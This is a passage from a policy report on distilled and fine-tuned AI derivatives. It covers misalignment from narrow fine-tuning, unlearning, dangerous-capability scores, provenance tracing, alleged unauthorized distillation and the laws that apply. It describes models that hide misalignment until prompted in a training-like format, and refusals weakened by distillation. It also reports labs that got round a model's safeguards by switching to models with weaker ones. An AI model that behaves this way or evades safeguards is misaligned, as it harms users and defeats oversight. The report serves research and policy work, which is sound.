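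Mixing good examples in with the bad ones may only hide the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when asked to answer in a format resembling the code examples, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards did not remove this misbehaviour. A specialized model's owner should therefore test it on prompts that resemble its training data as well as on general questions.

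### The risk from ordinary specialization

Most companies do not set out to train on bad advice. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and the increase in misbehaviour was close to zero. Narrow training on sound answers therefore seems unlikely to cause emergent misalignment, although it can still weaken refusals. An email sorter trained on mostly correct folder names should be at low risk.

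The risk is higher for a model that drafts replies. If the company's past replies routinely misled customers about refunds, the student would learn from a consistent pattern of deception. There is little evidence on how often real company data contains such a pattern.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict before training whether a dataset would make a model misbehave. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. Frontier models that made direct predictions from samples of the data did little better than chance. A purpose-built system did better, but was right only 69.7% of the time on a test set in which half of the cases were harmful. A company could use the system as a warning, but would still need to test the finished model.

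The same researchers found that even UltraChat, a widely used set of ordinary chats, contained examples that seemed to do some harm. Removing the examples their system flagged reduced the misalignment added by training in all four models they tried. But in open conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to be sure of.

### When distillation leaves something behind

Distillation can also remove an ability. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing dangerous knowledge, but they usually suppress the knowledge rather than erase it, so a few steps of fine-tuning can bring it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a student with random starting parameters can learn the useful behaviour of such a model without the suppressed ability, because it imitates only the teacher's outputs, which no longer show that ability.

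Their method, UNDO, has three steps:

1. Train the model to suppress the unwanted ability.
2. Copy the model and add random noise to the copy's parameters, which damages whatever is still hidden there.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs.

Unlearning succeeds if fine-tuning the finished model can't quickly restore the ability. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO made unlearning more resistant to this kind of relearning on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks.

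The third step makes UNDO take much more compute than ordinary unlearning. According to the formula from the distillation scaling study, running a teacher as large as the student adds about a third to the compute for each training token. UNDO therefore takes less compute than retraining from scratch on cleaned data only if the copy needs fewer than three quarters as many tokens. Starting from a partly damaged model instead of a randomly initialized one should reduce the number of tokens needed.

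The email company's distillation offers no such benefit. Its student starts as a complete open-weight model, including any dangerous knowledge that model has, and there is no particular reason to expect training on emails to remove it. The base model's developer is in a much better position to remove that knowledge, and every derivative would then start without it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, took a step in this direction in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated only about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained.

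According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included far more reinforcement learning. If so, Moonshot probably cleaned only the later training data, and the new model retains whatever K3 absorbed from its original data. Finding and exploiting a security hole also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

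A company that builds on K3.1 Pro therefore starts with a model that is good at hacking, whatever the company wants it for. If Harvey moved Tenet from K3 to K3.1 Pro to get a better legal agent, its base model's hacking score would more than double. Someone with a collection of working attacks could also try to train the missing skill back in. The removal is still useful because a derivative's owner gets the lower hacking score without doing anything.

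### Dangerous capabilities in small derivatives

The best way to measure how much dangerous ability survives distillation would be to test a teacher and its student on the same dangerous tasks. The available measurements are less direct, and most concern knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Nova Premier | 84% | 66% |
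| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Nova Pro | about 82% | about 63% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

The Nova scores come from *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) and the others from *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). A model that guessed at random would score about 25%. GPT-OSS-120B, which can run on a powerful desktop computer, matched Llama 4 Maverick in biology. Nova Pro scored only two or three points below Nova Premier, a stronger model in the same family. Neither pair is known to be a teacher and student, but the results suggest a cheaper model can keep most of this textbook knowledge.

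Carrying out an attack is different because it takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step attack in 36% of attempts, but at 85% per step it will succeed in only 4%. A small loss of reliability that hardly shows on a multiple-choice test can therefore remove most of a model's ability to act alone. Small models are likely to lose this ability first, although a skilled person could make up for some of the loss by correcting the mistakes.

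Evidence from larger models also suggests that skill in cyberattacks may not pass easily to a student through a teacher's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a British government evaluation in which K3 did much worse than American models at cyber exploits. An American official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. If the accusation is true, K3 may have learned Fable's general skills but not its hacking ability, perhaps because Fable refuses most hacking requests and so supplies few examples. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% shows that any such protection can be short-lived, since a developer can build the skill with further training.

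*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures a model's dangerous knowledge separately from its willingness to help users with it. It tests knowledge with WMDP, because models rarely refuse the benchmark's mostly innocuous questions, and it tests willingness with openly harmful requests. The distinction matters for small derivatives because the same fine-tuning can affect knowledge and willingness differently. A student that has kept its base model's knowledge of biology but lost some of its refusals may be more dangerous than the base model, even if it is worse at almost everything else.

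## Public records: how many derivatives exist, who tests them and who can trace them

Nobody can test a derivative for lost refusals or hidden traits without knowing that it exists. The largest public list of derivatives is on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for download. If the email company published its sorter there, it could name the original open-weight model in a field on the sorter's page, and the site would link the two.

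In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these links for all 1.86 million models then on the site and used them to build family trees. They counted four kinds of link: fine-tuning, adapters, quantization and merging, which combines the parameters of several models.

### Family trees

One of the trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, 5 of them fine-tuned versions and 13 quantized ones. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tuned versions. One of those two has many more descendants than the other, so a fault in it could have spread to much of the tree without IBM changing anything.

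Across the whole site, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuning links. Each fine-tuned model has only one parent in these trees, so about 10% of all models had a stated fine-tuning parent. About 21% of those also had a grandparent, and 6% had a great-grandparent. Counting every kind of link, some family lines ran to nearly 40 generations.

The paper's analysis of licences covers 320,065 parent-child pairs, but the paper doesn't give the overall share of models with a stated parent. That share would be about 17% if each pair had a different child. This estimate is rough because a merged model has several parents and can appear in more than one pair.

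Fine-tuning is heavily concentrated on popular parent models. Based on the number of sibling pairs in the data, a randomly chosen fine-tuned model shares its parent with about 1,250 others on average. A few very large families raise this average, but it suggests that a safety improvement in one popular base model could reach thousands of derivatives if their owners retrain them.

The trees omit some real relationships because Laufer and colleagues could use only the information that model owners had entered. Different sizes of the same release, such as Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, also count as unrelated unless a model's page links them. If a developer distils a small model from its large one and publishes both, the data may show two separate families. The email company's page would have a similar gap, since none of the four kinds of link records which model supplied the training answers.

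For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), trained annotators sometimes had to look beyond the site, in papers and code repositories, to determine whether one model derived from another. Such checks are practical for a sample of important models but hardly for two million.

### Looser licences and thinner documentation

A licence is one of the few ways the developer of an open-weight model can restrict what people do with its derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that the derivative had a different licence from its parent in about 15% of the pairs they examined, or some 48,000 cases. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When a derivative of Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no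 such terms.

Some of these changes may breach the parent's licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. People who upload a model may instead be careless and pick a licence they know. Either way, someone who downloads the derivative may never learn about the original restrictions.

Documentation on Hugging Face takes the form of model cards, pages that can describe a model's purpose, training, performance and risks. About 67% of the models had a card, and the median card was 238 words long. Nearly all models with known relatives had one, but a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that training software wrote at least part of the text.

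### Uploads and actual use

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on February 28, 2026, about 44% more than Laufer and colleagues had counted. Nearly 734,000 had appeared since the start of September 2025, or about 4,000 a day. The total includes original models as well as derivatives, and models for images and speech as well as text.

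Most uploads attract little attention. Wu and colleagues excluded repositories less than six months old, and also those smaller than 300 mebibytes (about 315 megabytes) because small ones often contained no model. Of the remaining 967,002, only 66,909 (7%) had at least two likes. The size limit also excludes many working adapters. A rank-8 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 0.4% as many parameters as the model and would take up roughly 60 megabytes.

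Downloads measure use better than likes do, but still poorly. A company can download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, while an automated system that fetches the same file every hour adds about 720 downloads a month. Among the models that Wu and colleagues kept, the correlation between downloads and likes was only 0.36.

*The ATOM Report* (2026) lists the most downloaded open models by size as of May 23, 2026. Among those with 1 to 5 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct came first with 206.8 million downloads. All ten models listed in that group were Alibaba's or Meta's own releases. The list comes from a reviewed pool of candidates, so it may omit an equally popular derivative made by an outsider. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7% of downloads to models that had gone through two or more rounds of derivation.

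The number of uploads therefore overstates how many models are in real use, but it also leaves out most of the derivatives that matter for this report. A company has good reasons not to publish a model trained on its customers' emails. Customized models on Fireworks alone handle tens of trillions of tokens a day, and their owners don't have to publish any of them. Counting more uploads does not help estimate the number of private models, because the two can grow independently.

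### Safety tests on model cards

These studies show how well owners document derivatives, but not how often they test them for safety. Laufer and colleagues measured the length of model cards and signs of automatic writing. Wu and colleagues recorded 31 features of each model, including whether its metadata reported performance results, but no feature concerned safety tests. A third of the models in the 2025 data had no card, so at most two thirds could have reported a safety test in one. The real share is probably far lower, given how short most cards are.

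Earlier research reviewed by Wu and colleagues found that model owners vary widely in how fully they complete the evaluation and limitations sections of model cards. It also found better documentation among the 1,000 most downloaded models than among the 1,000 least downloaded. The share of well-documented models would therefore look higher if weighted by downloads than if every upload counted equally. But a popular parent model's good card can mislead users of a derivative if they assume the parent's test results apply to the derivative.

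A useful survey would have to distinguish derivatives that their owners tested from those whose cards copy the parent's results or contain no safety results. It would also have to check whether each test used the published version. The distillation experiments showed that a model can keep its refusals in one prompt format and lose them in another, so even results from testing the derivative itself may not apply to how a customer uses it.

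### The labs' own smaller models

The smaller models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell at least have an identifiable owner with the staff to test them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) confirms that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. It doesn't name the versions, so customers cannot tell from it whether a model such as Haiku or Nano is distilled.

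A lab can also watch how people use its smaller models after release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. The company chose the most notable cases, so they do not show how often each model is misused. Still, a company that releases a model for download would have no comparable record, because it cannot see what people do with their copies.

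The same report shows why one model's safeguards are a poor guide to another's. Employees of the Chinese lab Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, they then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

A lab has better reason to report a larger model's results in place of testing a smaller one when the larger model cannot carry out a dangerous task. A weaker student of that model probably cannot either, unless the lab has given it extra training in that field. If the larger model can carry out the task, the smaller one still needs its own test, because a cheaper model can keep most of a stronger one's dangerous knowledge, as the Nova scores suggested.

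Distillation can weaken refusals, as it did in the small Gemma, so they need a new test after each distillation. A safety report on a small OpenAI or Google model would miss such a change if it gave only the larger model's refusal rate.

### How to trace a derivative

When a model's page does not name its parent, an investigator can look for evidence in the model itself. The most direct method is to compare parameters. For matching blocks W and W′ from two models, the similarity is

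cos(W, W′) = (W·W′) / (‖W‖·‖W′‖)

A value of 1 means the two blocks are the same apart from scale. If fine-tuning changes a block by 5% of its length, in a direction unrelated to the original, the similarity is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999. Two random blocks of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters would typically score within about 0.0002 of zero. Real models are not completely random, but the gap between these scores is so large that mistakes should be rare when one model is an ordinary fine-tuned copy of the other.

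The investigator needs both models' files for this test. The test does not show which model came first, because the formula gives the same result in either order. Upload dates may settle the order, and Laufer and colleagues cite research in which models with larger parameter values tended to be higher in the family tree.

If the files are unavailable, the investigator can send the suspect model and its possible parent the same prompts and count how often they give the same next token. Suppose unrelated models agree on 50% of 1,000 prompts and these two agree on 60%. The standard error is 1.6 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But similar training data can also make unrelated models agree, so the investigator has to compare the suspect with many unrelated models to learn how much agreement is normal.

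*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for several of a model's ancestors at once. In one type of test case, a pool of ten candidates contains the model's parent, its grandparent and eight unrelated models. The correct answers come from the parent field on Hugging Face, and the researchers excluded models that did not state a parent, so the test cases consist of models whose ancestry somebody had already declared.

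A method that works well on ten candidates can fail on a much larger group. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a test finds 90% of true ancestors and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. On the ten candidates, it would flag on average 1.8 true ancestors and 0.08 unrelated models, so about 96% of the models it flagged would be true ancestors. If an investigator used it to compare the suspect with all 2.67 million models on Hugging Face, it would wrongly flag about 26,700. Output tests are therefore more useful for checking a particular suspicion than for searching the whole site.

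Before releasing a model, developers can also prepare to trace its derivatives by training in a fingerprint, which is a secret question with an unusual answer. If an unrelated model has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving each of two such answers, and the chances are independent, it has a one-in-a-million chance of giving both. To run the test, the developer only needs to be able to put questions to the suspected derivative. However, further training may erase the answers, so a failed test does not show that a model is unrelated.

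A watermark marks the text a model writes. In a simple version, the software secretly divides the vocabulary in half before each token and makes the model favour one half. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured tokens. For g favoured tokens out of n, the test statistic is

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

If 240 of 400 tokens are favoured, z is 4, a score that about 3 in every 100,000 ordinary texts would reach by chance. If 120 of 200 tokens are favoured, the share is the same, but z is only 2.8, which about 2 in every 1,000 ordinary texts would reach by chance. The test requires the secret key and enough text.

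A student trained only on a teacher's text is much harder to trace than a fine-tuned copy. If the email company starts from Qwen and trains on Claude's answers, the student's parameters will resemble Qwen's and contain nothing copied from Claude. The student's answers may resemble Claude's, but any model trained on public text that Claude helped to write might show the same resemblance. The company's emails are also unlikely to include the secret question that triggers a fingerprint, so the student probably won't learn the response that would identify its teacher.

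The student might learn a slight preference for the tokens the watermark favours. If 52% of its tokens were favoured instead of 60%, the developer would need 10,000 tokens instead of 400 to reach the same z-score of 4. More tokens would not help with a model that only returns folder names, because the email determines the answer and the model has no choice of tokens that could carry a watermark.

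| Method | What the investigator needs | Trace in a fine-tuned copy | Trace in a student trained only on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both models' files | Strong | None from the teacher, strong from the base model |
| Comparing outputs | Answers from both models and many unrelated ones | Often clear | Weaker, and shared training data can imitate it |
| Fingerprint | The secret questions and access to the suspect | Clear if it survives training | Unlikely |
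| Watermark | The secret key and a lot of the suspect's text | None if separate software adds the watermark | Possibly a weak one |

### Distillation without permission

Unlike other investigators, the teacher model's developer can see the requests the model received. In 2026, American labs used records of such requests to accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission.

On February 12, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Taipei Times (2026), the memo accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, and OpenAI had begun raising concerns privately soon after the release of DeepSeek-R1. The News reports that the evidence included accounts that OpenAI linked to DeepSeek employees. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that Google issued a warning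 the same week. In written testimony to Congress that April, Mahmood named Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that had accused Chinese firms.

On February 23, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The requests stood out because large numbers of accounts sent very similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, such as coding and tool use. Anthropic then identified the labs using network addresses, account information and reports from other companies. Information attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

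Anthropic's September report has much higher counts and accuses seven labs:

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
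| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | – | no count |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them Alibaba's. The table covers different periods, so it does not give a reliable growth rate for any one lab. In June, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) places that campaign between April 22 and June 5.

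Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If this is right, those customers could not tell which model was answering them, and any safety test they ran through the service may have measured Claude.

Anthropic writes that its safeguards do not transfer to a model distilled without permission. The filters that run alongside Claude are separate software, so distillation cannot copy them. Whether the distilled model learns to refuse depends on its training data, as the earlier experiments showed. Anthropic also reports that its own research found distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. It gives no figures for this, and Kimi K3's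 weak results in the British hacking evaluation suggest that the transfer of capabilities may be limited.

The US government made its own accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and list variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the teacher models. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot as well (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

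Some details in the agencies' account are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025, months after R1. Later updates to V3 might explain this. The agencies' list of Moonshot's teacher models includes GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI lets anyone download. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Anthropic's September report, however, Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus, and the attempt on Fable described there was by Zhipu.

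China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June. It also quotes a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the claims an attempt to hold back China's progress; Anthropic later accused SenseTime too.

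In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers were also sceptical that Kimi K3 had been distilled, citing a lack of evidence and the model's technical innovations. Distillation and innovation can both contribute to a model, so the innovations do not rule out distillation. Anthropic's traffic records are better evidence of who collected its answers than of how much those answers improved a finished model. Outsiders cannot inspect the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

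The dispute affects many companies that had no part in it. All four labs that made up Vercel's open-weight share in June and July are among the accused. Harvey and Cursor built on Kimi models, and Thomson Reuters built on Qwen3.5, which Anthropic says Alibaba trained on Claude's reasoning. Thomson Reuters avoided large-scale distillation itself, but its model may still be an undeclared derivative of Claude.

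### Who can see which models

The public can inspect derivatives on Hugging Face but often can't trace their full ancestry or tell whether anyone uses them. How much an outsider can see of a private model depends on where it runs and how its owner trained it.

An inference provider is best placed to count the customized models it hosts. It knows which base model each adapter uses and how many tokens the adapter handles, and it could test each adapter automatically. But if the customer trained the adapter elsewhere, the provider may not know where the training answers came from. A contract may also forbid the provider from reading the customer's requests.

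The developer of an open-weight base model can count downloads and find public derivatives that name the model as a parent, but it receives no notice when a company trains a private copy. The developer of a closed teacher model can see every request but not what the customer does with the answers. The email company's 100,000 requests would look the same whether it only filed the emails or also saved the folder names to train a student model.

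| Models | Public | Inference provider | Parent's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public derivative that names its parent | The model and its stated parent | The same, plus traffic if it hosts the model | The same as the public |
| Public derivative that names no parent | The model only | The same, plus traffic if it hosts the model | Its relation to the parent, after a successful test |
| A lab's own smaller model | Whatever the lab publishes | Traffic, if it hosts the model | Full ancestry, and traffic on the lab's own service |
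| Private derivative on a provider's hardware | Nothing | The base model and traffic, but not always the teacher | Nothing, or the requests if it sold the training answers |
| Private derivative on the company's own hardware | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, or the requests if it sold the training answers |

If the email company trains its sorter on answers its own clerks wrote and runs it in its own building, nobody outside the company can see that the sorter exists. If Claude wrote the answers instead, Anthropic has a record of the requests but cannot see the sorter.

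## Legal texts: which rules reach a distilled derivative

Regulators will probably never hear of the email company's sorter unless a law requires the company to report it. Most of the new AI laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, because developers can estimate a model's training compute before the model is finished. Distilled models need relatively little compute of their own, so many fall outside these laws.

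The laws are easier to compare using an example in which a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on 1 billion tokens written by a larger model. The open-weight model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count about six operations per parameter for each training token, as does the distillation scaling study. The original training therefore took about 7.2×10^23 operations and the fine-tuning about 4.8×10^19, or 1/15,000 as many. By the Commission's figures, one NVIDIA H100 chip running at half its peak speed could do the fine-tuning in about 27 hours.

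| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Operations in this case | Relation to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 7.2×10^23 | 7.2 times the threshold |
| EU, modifier takes on a provider's duties | 2.4×10^23, a third of the original compute | 4.8×10^19 | 1/5,000 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | 7.2×10^23 | 1/14 |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10^26 | 7.2×10^23 | 1/139 |

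### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model, but not on the company that fine-tunes it. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only an indicator. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech would not count.

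The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer that releases the model under a genuinely open licence is exempt from the first two duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

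The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In the worked case, the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. If it could not find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold would be a third of 10^23 FLOP, still about 700 times the compute it used.

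The rule excludes even derivatives trained with a lot of compute. Harvey used roughly 150 GPUs for two months to train its legal model, Tenet. If these were H100s running at half speed, they performed about 3.8×10^23 operations, half as many as the original training in the worked case. But Tenet's base, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. The one-third threshold would therefore be at least 3.3×10^24 operations, almost nine times what Harvey used.

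A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. If it modifies a systemic-risk model, however, it takes on the full duties for such models. The Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold for now, and its *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional.

Compute is a poor measure of whether a modification makes a model less safe. A few harmful examples can remove a model's refusals, as the distillation experiments showed. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,500 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 3.6×10^16 operations, and the one-third rule requires nearly seven million times as many. The Commission could argue that removing the refusals of a systemic-risk model significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of the compute used. The guidelines allow this argument because they call for a case-by-case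 assessment, but companies that rely on the one-third figure would not expect it.

Keeping a model in-house does not automatically exempt it. The Commission also counts a general-purpose model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a service for others or for processes that affect people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are out of scope. The email company's sorter is exempt because the modification is small, and it would still be exempt if the company sold it.

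These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the one-third rule is a correct reading of the Act.

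### How the EU counts a teacher's compute

To decide whether a model poses a systemic risk, a developer has to add up all the compute that contributed to its abilities. This includes the compute used to train any weights the model started from, so a derivative's total includes the compute of its base model. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, even answers the developer later discarded. The total excludes the compute used to train the teacher model and to generate synthetic data that anyone can download.

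For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly changes the parameters. The company in the worked case therefore excludes the compute the teacher model used to generate text, and compares 4.8×10^19 operations with the one-third threshold.

Counting the teacher's writing of the training data would make little difference, even if the rules required it. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2×10^11 operations per token, so writing a billion tokens takes about 2×10^20 operations, four times as many as the fine-tuning. If the company kept only one answer in ten, the total would rise to 2×10^21, still less than 1% of the threshold.

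The way of counting matters more for a student trained from scratch. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model entirely on 15 trillion tokens of private text generated by the same teacher. Generating this text takes 3×10^24 operations, which brings the student's total to about 3.7×10^24. If the teacher had more than about 310 billion active parameters, the total would pass 10^25 and the student would count as a systemic-risk model. If someone had already published the same text, the student would be equally capable, but its total would be only 7.2×10^23.

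A developer that buys training text generated by a closed model may be unable to do this calculation, because sellers rarely disclose their models' active parameter counts. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, but the developer would have to guess that number.

The EU treats a lab's own derivatives differently. The Commission counts everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and it names distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. So if OpenAI or Google makes a smaller version of a systemic-risk model, the duty to assess risks may cover both. This is clearest when the smaller version reuses the original weights. A student model that starts from random parameters has its own training run, so a lab could argue that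 it is a separate model with much lower total training compute.

### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The model in the worked case is far below that threshold, because it took 7.2×10^23 operations to train and fine-tuning added almost nothing.

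Because compute is counted cumulatively, a derivative could in principle become a frontier model. If a base model took 9.5×10^25 operations and further training added 6×10^24, the total would be just over the threshold. But to be a frontier developer under the law, a person must have used, or intend to use, that much compute. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars has not done so, and it seems to have no duties even though its model meets the definition of a frontier model.

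The strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. A bank with billions in revenue could run thousands of small derivatives without reporting any of them, because revenue alone does not bring a company under the law.

The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the text defined the term as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

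The governor signed that version on December 19, 2025, but an amendment signed on March 27, 2026 brought the law closer to California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment deleted the distillation clause and replaced the law's spending test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the clause was deleted before it could apply to anyone.

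The original clause would not have covered the worked case either. The 27 hours of chip time cost about $80 at $3 per hour. The teacher's billion tokens would add $25,000 at $25 per million, and the total would still be a small fraction of $5 million. An email sorter also lacks capabilities similar to a frontier model's.

The clause would have mattered more for the labs' own cheaper models. A lab can easily spend more than $5 million distilling a model it plans to sell to millions of people. The original text would have counted that model as a frontier model and required it to have its own safety testing, but the amended text counts it only if it passes 10^26 operations itself.

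### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. China uses no compute threshold, so in practice these requirements apply to most public chatbots, whatever the size of the model.

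The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, has a simpler procedure for products that directly call an already filed model. Their providers register with a local office instead of going through a full filing. By the end of 2024, the regulator had listed 302 filed services, and local offices had registered another 105 products that year.

A fine-tuned derivative may not qualify for the simpler procedure, because its parameters differ from those of the filed model. If the company in the worked case offered its model to the Chinese public as a chatbot, it would probably need to make a separate full filing. China would then be the only place compared here where such a small derivative must be tested before release.

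The test also resembles what the distillation experiments suggest is necessary. In technical requirements issued in 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The committee also told providers building on another company's model to choose one that had been filed.

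These questions test political censorship as well as safety, so a good score is little evidence of whether a model would help with, for example, a cyberattack. The measures also exempt models that a company uses without offering a service to the public, so the email sorter would need no filing, and neither would most of the private derivatives that are hardest for outsiders to see.

### US federal proposals

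Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier AI, and the main proposals of 2026 do little about derivatives. Anthropic's June framework for legislation (2026) would cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 operations, if they also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research annually. The company in the worked case would fall below the compute threshold by a factor of 14, and probably below the financial thresholds too.

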